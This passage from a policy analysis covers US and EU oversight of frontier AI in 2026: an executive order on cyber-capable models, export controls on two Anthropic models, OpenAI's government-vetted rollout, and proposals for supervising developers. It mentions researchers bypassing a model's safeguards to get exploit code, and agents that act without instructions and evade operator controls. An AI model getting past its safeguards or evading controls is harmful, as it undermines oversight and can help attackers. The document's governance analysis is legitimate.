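2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and others.
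3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and everyone else's. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI, which has the testing agreements, has no role of its own in the designation, though the agencies consult its parent institute, among others, when they design the process.

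The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because it applies only to that section and a later clause preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Another clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore still restrict a model under export law, and the developer couldn't sue on the ground that the President had disclaimed licensing. Commerce restricted two models ten days after the order.

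### The export order against Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence "until further notice". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened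 civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. As written, it would also have covered British government testers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets its export bureau inform a particular person that certain exports need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The government can send one without publishing anything, and the public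 read this one only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

Both grounds are open to dispute. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. The answer isn't obvious, because the model's weights never leave the company's computers. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce had lifted the controls by then, which left both questions open.

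The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored access. Sources differ on the length of the episode because the controls lasted 18 days but Fable's users went without it for 19.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified any of this, because most of the public evidence comes from the company. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic summarized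 their view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had treated as grounds for a shutdown.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests). It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models" and to report malicious activity. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that he said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance scheme.

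Anthropic had let government officials attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and it warned publicly at launch that people would probably find some ways around them. The public record doesn't show which agency did the testing, how long it had, whether it saw a version without safeguards, or which internal results Anthropic shared. It is therefore impossible to tell from this record whether the government's testers missed Amazon's technique or found something similar and thought it minor.

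### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On Wednesday, June 24, while both Anthropic models were still unavailable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for it. The Information first reported this. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. The article also cites a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. In a memo quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview.

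*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the GPT-5.6 preview began on June 26 with about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 13 days later, on July 9, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on its community forum.

Officials did not use a licence requirement. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) noted the contrast with Anthropic's position. The framework that the June order called for didn't exist yet, so the restriction's only legal basis was OpenAI's consent. But OpenAI consented just after officials had shown what they could do to a company's main product. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get to a wide release quickly. He also said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

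OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before the launch. That could mean anything from a slide presentation to weeks of hands-on testing. The record does not show whether officials ran the model themselves, received it without safeguards, or saw any unfavourable results.

Both companies gave the government some information before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether fuller disclosure would have changed what officials did in either case.

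### The framework due in August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for publication of the review framework by early September. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly not received a preview. At the beginning of December, there was still no sign that the White House had published the framework. The June order requires the benchmark to be secret and developers' information to be confidential, but it gives no reason to withhold the rest, such as when the 30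 days begin or how officials choose partners.

Developers may have commercial reasons to volunteer for review. Several executives told TechTarget that customers, especially government agencies and regulated industries, could come to expect a federal review, and that a vendor could use one to win their trust. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet warned against treating a review as a guarantee of safety. Buyers are more likely to make that mistake when they can't read what the reviewers check. Horwitz also thought that large developers would find the process easier, because they have mature security programmes and can tolerate delays.

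### Five questions about fair procedure

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models for security before release is reasonable. Her concern is whether officials follow a procedure or simply use their discretion. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. These are the answers for the order and for the two cases of that summer:

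| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified cyber threshold | Commerce named the models in a letter | No published criterion |
| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days, with no rule for what follows | No limit; it took 18 days | No published limit; it took 13 days |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Developer and government together; no criteria | The government; no published criteria | The government, customer by customer; no published criteria |
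| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order gives it no right to sue | Apply for a licence, or negotiate | Refuse the request and take the consequences |
| What will the public be told? | The order requires no public report | What Anthropic chose to say, and a letter that Bloomberg obtained | What OpenAI chose to say, and a leaked memo |

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether a model will need review. The order lets a developer ask about its own model, but the answer gives other developers no guidance. Export law shows one way to make review more predictable. For decades, its thresholds for encryption, measured in bits, have been public, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. AI thresholds are usually set by the computing power used in training: 10^26 operations in earlier American rules and proposals, and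 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. But a developer can stay just under a threshold, or make a model much more capable with further training that uses little computing power. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

When the time runs out, De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release unless officials invoke a named legal power and give reasons. The American AI Security Act has a similar default. She plainly thinks an open-ended delay is worse than an unexamined release. That seems right for a model that mostly writes code, but it is much less clear for one that might help someone attack a power grid.

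Her question about access deserves more attention than it gets. She put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August. An approved bank or software company can use the new model to find its own weaknesses weeks before competitors can, so officials who pick the customers are also deciding, in effect, which companies get a head start. A small firm or university researcher seeking approval has no published standard to meet.

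Anthropic's case shows why she asks for written reasons and an appeal. The company had received only verbal evidence when it had to comply, so it had to reconstruct the finding it was contesting. OpenAI had even less to contest, because it had received only a request, not a decision. She also wants the public to get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The trend is toward less disclosure. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

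A process could meet all five of De Mooy's criteria and still miss a dangerous model, because the criteria concern fairness to developers and the public. They still have some bearing on safety, because if officials give reasons, outside experts can point out when the officials have misread the evidence.

### The case for secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Once a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores are no longer a good measure of ability. A published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA would also help foreign intelligence services. And developers will share less if they expect their trade secrets to leak. The Congressional Research Service adds that holding sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

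These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, the detailed results and the companies' files, but not to the time limits, the possible outcomes or the standards for choosing partners. Three of the largest developers have already seen a draft, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors, Congress and the public.

The order's speed is easier to defend. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived. If the bypass had given any customer the hacking ability of Mythos, each further day could have meant break-ins at hospitals or banks, and a process of public notice and comment would have taken months. An official who doesn't yet know how bad the problem is may sensibly stop the model first and investigate afterwards. This argument supports a short emergency stop with a deadline for producing evidence, but not an order with no time limit or stated reason, especially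 if, as Anthropic claims, a test on a few older models was enough to show that the bypass added little.

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would leave the order's voluntary design in place. It objected that the NSA Director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. Under the first change, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers for funding. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. Under the second, CAISI's parent institute, NIST, would publish criteria for trusted partners,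 based on what an organisation does.

Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would answer De Mooy's question about access. The research centres would be independent of the developers, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA that it is wrong. Using them would also add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

### The White House Accord

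On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both during training and in use, and to stop them from breaking into systems they are not meant to reach. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and the Accord also calls for an outside auditor and board oversight. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

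The Accord is not legally binding. It gives the government no right to see a model, control its release date or impose penalties. In one respect it reaches further into the company than the June order, because the controls apply during training, before there is a release to review. NIST, the NSA and CISA have since issued ten voluntary practices for incidents at that stage in which an AI agent acts without instructions and bypasses its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

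Officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies hire the auditors themselves. If a company misses a deadline, officials can complain or, at their discretion, apply the kind of pressure they used in June.

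## Continuous supervision of developers

Unlike the White House Accord, supervision would give officials access of their own and the legal power to act on what they learn.

Wills proposes banning the training of large models without supervision, so a developer that refused supervision would be training illegally. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. They would largely decide for themselves how to respond, from giving informal advice to revoking the developer's licence.

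Unlike an approval agency, which examines one product at a time, a supervisor examines the company itself for as long as it develops AI. The supervisor can intervene while a model is still being trained or while only the company's own staff are using it. The European AI Office has some powers of this kind, but no government yet supervises AI developers as closely as Wills suggests.

Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a demanding test for using supervision, because supervision gives officials power, sometimes with little oversight. Under this test, governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. Wills thinks that supervision of frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta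 meets this test. The last condition seems the hardest to establish, since nobody has tried supervision on an AI developer and its record in banking is mixed.

### Why supervise the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for regulating companies instead of models. They compare banks with drug companies. It makes sense to examine a drug itself, because it rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts managing its risks badly, so American law regulates the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used model depends on how well the developer keeps watching for new attacks.

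They would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. The usual alternative is a threshold of computing power, but they point out that this can quickly fail to cover capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. It is also hard to say what counts towards a threshold. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the company could count the repeated work once or twice. Spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly.

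Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal the secret of a better training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep models secure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with one model that is very good at carrying out long plans but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Each might pass a test on its own, so a reviewer who looks at one model at a time would miss the danger the two could pose together.

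They also worry that a rule applying only to models with some dangerous property would give developers a reason not to look for that property. A rule based on spending applies regardless of test results.

Their argument covers whom to regulate but not how strictly. A company that exceeded the spending threshold might face full supervision or only have to file an annual report. A high threshold would also miss a small company that got close to the frontier cheaply, perhaps by training on the outputs of a larger company's model.

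### One release under supervision

Suppose a developer called Alder is about to train its next model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, illustrated its proposal with a fictional year at a company called Unicorn AI, and most of the deadlines in this example come from that account. The supervisor's powers over training and launch follow Wills.

1. Training notice, March. The supervisor asks how much computing power the run will use, what new abilities Alder expects, how it will test for them, and who can get at the weights. Alder sends its plan, including the test results at which it promises to stop or add safeguards. The supervisor may suggest more tests or better security, and may insist on them if the plan looks careless.
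2. Training, June. The supervisor asks for test results as they come in, including failed and repeated runs. The examiners notice that a hacking test that took six weeks on the last model took two weeks this time, and they ask why. Alder answers that it automated the grading and dropped some slow tasks. The examiners may question the engineers and tell Alder to restore the tasks.
3. Notice of internal use, September 1. Alder tells the supervisor that its staff will start using the model in 45 days. The supervisor asks for a version without safeguards and the computing power to test it. Alder supplies both, and a separate government team has 30 days to run tests that Alder has never seen. The team may ask for more time if it gives a reason in writing. If it finds nothing in the time it has, Alder may go ahead.
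4. Dispute, October 1. The government team gets further at hacking than Alder's own testers did, and past a limit in Alder's plan. The supervisor sends a letter setting out the findings and asks for a response within seven days. Alder offers to repeat its tests with better methods and to add safeguards. Internal use has to wait until the supervisor accepts the repairs, which takes a few weeks.
5. Public release, January. The supervisor asks for the version that customers will use, and for evidence that its safeguards work. Alder provides the model and a list of the ways testers got around the safeguards. The supervisor may let the launch go ahead, delay it, or have Alder give hospitals and power companies the model first so that they can prepare.
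6. Review after release, April. The supervisor asks what users have done with the model that the tests didn't predict. Alder reports a way around one of its filters and the number of accounts it has closed. The supervisor may order a fix or restrict a feature, and if it turns out that Alder hid the problem, it may threaten the licence. It may also make the better hacking tests compulsory for every developer, as the regulator in ARI's story does.

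An agency that controlled only public releases would have had no say until January, after Alder's staff had been using the model for about two months. It would also have been unlikely to notice that the test had been shortened, because the examiners found this only by comparing the test with the previous year's.

The company in ARI's story gives in within a few weeks. A real developer might hold out longer, especially when a rival is about to release something better. It could argue that the government's testers reached the limit only by working much harder than any criminal would.

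### The bargain behind it

Wills expects companies to cooperate partly because openness earns them lighter treatment. When Alder admits in June that it dropped some tasks, the examiners could ask it to restore them, which would make its engineers more willing to answer the next question. If the examiners fined Alder instead, it would probably have its lawyers answer the next one.

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the theory behind this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most, forms the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and, at the top, revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company resists, and comes back down when it starts to cooperate. Punishing first antagonises companies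 that would have complied anyway, but companies soon take advantage of a regulator that never punishes. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the harshest sanctions make persuasion work, even if the regulator hardly ever uses them.

Intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe ones. A regulator that can only revoke licences will seldom do so, and companies know this. Revoking the licence of a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other businesses would do a lot of damage, so an AI supervisor would need milder sanctions, such as a two-week delay, a limit on internal use or the loss of one feature.

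The bargain works only if the supervisor also has a reasonable chance of finding out what a company hides. Suppose that admitting a bad result delays Alder by four weeks, and that getting caught hiding it delays Alder by twenty. Hiding the result then leads to less delay on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in five. The chance may well be that low if examiners can only read what Alder sends them.

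Companies must also believe that the lighter treatment is real. They have reason to doubt it, because a supervisor who went easy on an honest company will look foolish if its model later hurts someone. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the blueprint that the Unicorn story illustrates, therefore proposes writing some of the bargain into law. Nobody could penalise a developer just for a truthful disclosure, or for an error in its filings on automated research that it found and corrected in good faith. But a developer that reported crossing a safety limit would still have to stop and fix the problem, so an honest report would still delay its work.

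Finally, both sides must expect to deal with each other for years. Banks do expect this, but an AI developer that thinks its survival depends on its next model may not care much about a supervisor's goodwill the year after.

### How supervision has worked in banking

Bank supervision in the United States is the best-known working example of continuous supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and ask how the managers became comfortable with a decision. They mostly judge whether the bank manages its risks well, and only sometimes check the underlying figures.

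Some of these examiners have desks inside the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, tends to station staff there permanently. British supervisors usually don't, since they can do nearly all of the work remotely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants because there is machinery to inspect. Most supervision of AI developers could probably be done remotely, as with banks, except when inspectors need to examine a model's weights.

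Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on matters such as capital, management and liquidity, which is the ability to pay depositors on demand. A bad rating can block a merger or raise the price of deposit insurance. The ratings are confidential, which makes banks more willing to talk and prevents a poor rating from starting a run on the bank. But it also means that outsiders can't see whether supervisors are doing anything about a problem.

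Continuous supervision can fail, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own work that April. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, its supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. They had also begun drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing other problems, but they never delivered it. When the bank closed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

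The review mainly blamed the bank's managers and board, but it also criticized the supervisors. They had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Changes in policy had encouraged them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, so they kept collecting evidence of a problem they already knew about.

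Access to a company therefore isn't enough. The supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank could ask for almost any document they wanted, and the calculation that showed the danger was standard in their field. AI supervisors will often have to decide on much weaker evidence, because there is no agreed way to measure the safety of a model. They will be at least as tempted as the bank's supervisors were to wait for one more test.

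One remedy is to decide in advance what happens when a test result crosses a limit, so that acting doesn't depend on anyone's courage at the time. In the Alder example, internal use stops because Alder's own plan promised safeguards at that limit, and the supervisor only has to enforce that promise. But this works only for dangers that somebody thought to test for.

One bank failure also can't show how well supervision works overall. The public usually doesn't hear when supervisors talk a bank out of a bad decision, so failures are much easier to count than successes.

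The comparison with banking has another limit. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) points out that supervisors could once read the scorecard a bank used for its decisions, a short list of factors with fixed weights. Banks now rent AI models that keep changing and don't always give the same answer, and supervisors can't inspect these that way. A frontier developer's supervisor would have the same difficulty with the company's main product.

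### The ARI blueprint

ARI published its blueprint, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in August 2026, two months after officials had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ARI called those interventions a de facto licensing scheme and complained that no law or proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate. State laws make developers publish a safety plan but don't guarantee that the plan is adequate.

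The blueprint would cover any developer that has started to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each such developer would publish a safety plan covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The government would set minimum standards for these plans and raise them over time. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its plan and whether the plan meets the standards. ARI would let outside auditors help check whether developers follow their plans, but never whether the plans meet the standards, because that is a decision about how much safety the public should get.

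There aren't yet enough qualified outside auditors, so the government would do all the examining at first. If an official later certifies that enough auditors exist for a particular risk, the work would shift to them in two stages. In the first, the developer would choose one auditor for that risk, and the government would keep examining alongside it. In the second, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would still do some examinations itself so that its staff could judge the quality of the auditors' work. Developers would pay the auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer.

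Developers would also report how much of their AI research they have automated, both every quarter and within four business days of any large change. In the Unicorn story, the resident examiners file their own estimates of the same figures. If the two sets of numbers differ widely, someone has made a mistake or isn't telling the truth. This check takes little effort, but it works only if the examiners don't get their numbers from the same people at the company.

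Although ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's, parts of the blueprint look more like approval. In the Unicorn story, the company can't use a new model, even internally, until the government has had 30 days to test it. But training needs no licence, and the company may go ahead if the testers find nothing in time. This is close to the American AI Security Act, with examiners already inside the company when the review period starts. They would spot a missing document more easily than an agency that had never dealt with the developer.

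ARI's proposal would give officials less room to act in an emergency than the FRONTIER Act, under which a company could wait about six weeks for a judge. ARI's emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The number of examiners needed looks manageable. ARI's story has 12 supervised companies with 10 to 12 resident examiners each, or 120 to 144 people, plus the teams that test models. The Federal Reserve's eight teams in 2014 had 120 to 160 people in total. Most countries have enough people who understand bank accounts to fill that many posts, but far fewer who understand how a frontier model works.

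### Objections

Capture is the most familiar worry. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way, or may hope for a job there. Wills accepts that capture is a particular danger when the company can pay much more than the government. Bank and nuclear regulators can reduce the risk by moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before they work for a company they have supervised, or examining the same question at every company at once, which makes special treatment easier to see. ARI includes rotation and limits on changing jobs.

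These protections against capture also make it harder to retain knowledge and hire good people, and the problem is probably worse in AI than in banking. A supervisor who moves on after five years takes away much of what they know about the company. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so an examiner who can't work for any of them for several years gives up many of the best-paid jobs in the field. Wills replies that government can offer public service and real influence over decisions, and in ARI's story the testing team works for a national laboratory with special powers over hiring and pay. Both would probably help, but developers would still pay more.

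Ayres and Braithwaite instead wanted to guard against regulatory capture by giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with the company, so that somebody would notice if the regulator became too lenient. For AI, that information includes trade secrets and sometimes instructions for doing harm, so an ordinary campaign group couldn't be given all of it. A few outside experts with security clearances might be able to do the same job.

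Critics also fear arbitrary decisions. Supervisors can treat two companies differently without explaining why, and companies may not know what they have to do to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed what this can look like, though export officials issued it, not supervisors. ARI would limit discretion by tying standards, penalties and emergency orders to criteria in the statute. That is fairer to developers, but every extra requirement for evidence gives a hesitant supervisor another reason to wait, which is part of what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. Temporary emergency powers with a quick court hearing seem a better protection than a high burden of proof for every supervisory action.

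Leaks are a more practical problem, since a supervisor would hold secrets from every frontier developer. Supervisors could reduce the risk by examining weights only at the company's offices, so that there is no second copy to steal. But testers who work on the company's computers may reveal their tests to the company, which could then train its next model to pass them. In ARI's story, the testers work in an isolated environment that the government controls, which protects the tests but makes the government responsible for keeping the model secure.

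Wills also expects pressure to make supervisors responsible for other issues, such as privacy or discrimination, which would distract them from the worst risks. A narrow mandate would help, provided that another agency deals with those issues.

Even a well-staffed supervisor can't read everything, so it has to rely on the company to sort and summarise its own records. Financial rules forbid bankers to discuss business on personal messaging accounts so that supervisors can obtain their messages, but bankers can still talk privately in person. Supporters of supervision answer that evasion is a bigger problem for every other form of review. They are probably right, since an examiner who saw last year's tests has some chance of noticing that one is missing, which an agency that receives only a finished report usually lacks.

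## What the law makes developers disclose, and who checks it

The laws that already bind frontier developers rely mostly on finished reports. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines these state laws. None of the laws, state or European, requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before releasing its model. How much regulators learn depends on what the developer has to file and whether anyone can check it.

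### The laws side by side

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps developers can take to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter, as Kodama and Chen note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for developers' staff. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and access, because it will know less about what they do.

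| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models on the EU market trained with at least 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office exempts them | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; the stricter duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
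| What the developer files | A notice, a safety framework and a report on each model | A framework, a report on each model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same, with a more detailed framework |
| Timing | Notice and framework before release; model report normally by release day | Model report on or before release day | Much the same as in California |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and internal-use summaries | The public, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
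| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| False statements | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

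Illinois's SB 315 has the same main parts as the other two state laws, and will also require independent audits from 2028.

The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covers more models. The lists of risks differ too. Both the Code and SB 53 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The Code adds harmful manipulation, while SB 53 adds serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, such as murder, extortion or theft. A developer whose model was very good at manipulating voters would have to assess that risk for Europe but not for California.

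For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Whether either penalty would deter the developer from hiding something depends on how much it would gain by doing so.

### The European route, step by step

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the supervision example, has signed the Code and wants to sell its next model in Europe.

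1. Notification. Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of the training run reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Training can continue in the meantime.
2. Safety framework. Alder has to settle its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how Alder tests its models, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will use. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
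3. Testing. Alder's own staff test the model, and so should independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access for evaluators. Where the risks justify it, they should also get a version with few safeguards, the model's internal signals and its written reasoning.
4. Model report. Alder describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and sets out what would make that explanation fail. This is close to a safety case. The AI Office normally gets the report by release day, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.
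5. Incident reports. Alder has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must include an analysis of the root cause.

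The 20 days in the third step would give outside testers much more time than the few days they have sometimes had. But this is only a recommendation, and the developer chooses the evaluators.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and developers that refuse or mislead it face fines. If the answers are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Office issued its first binding requests in late August 2026.

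None of this amounts to approval, because Alder doesn't need a reply to its notification or framework. Officials might first read the model report on the day customers get the model, or even three weeks later. Their power to restrict or withdraw a model is closer to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act than to approval, because they must find a reason before they act.

This timing is a tolerable weakness for a hosted model, since the Office can read the report in the first weeks and order changes. An order may come too late for a model with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

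The rule on incomplete answers is probably the most useful part of the European law for a regulator worried about missing tests. A developer that runs a test five times and reports only the best run has not lied outright. But if the AI Office asked for the results of every run, that answer is incomplete and the Commission can fine the developer. The Office has to think to ask for every run, because a developer asked only how the model scored may answer truthfully and leave out the other four.

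### California's law

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the ten subjects these rules must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, and how it keeps people from stealing or altering unreleased weights.

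The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the promises in its own framework, so those promises have legal force that a company's blog post lacks. But the law sets no minimum for how safe the promised practices must be. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less, or by writing promises so vague that nobody can prove it broke them.

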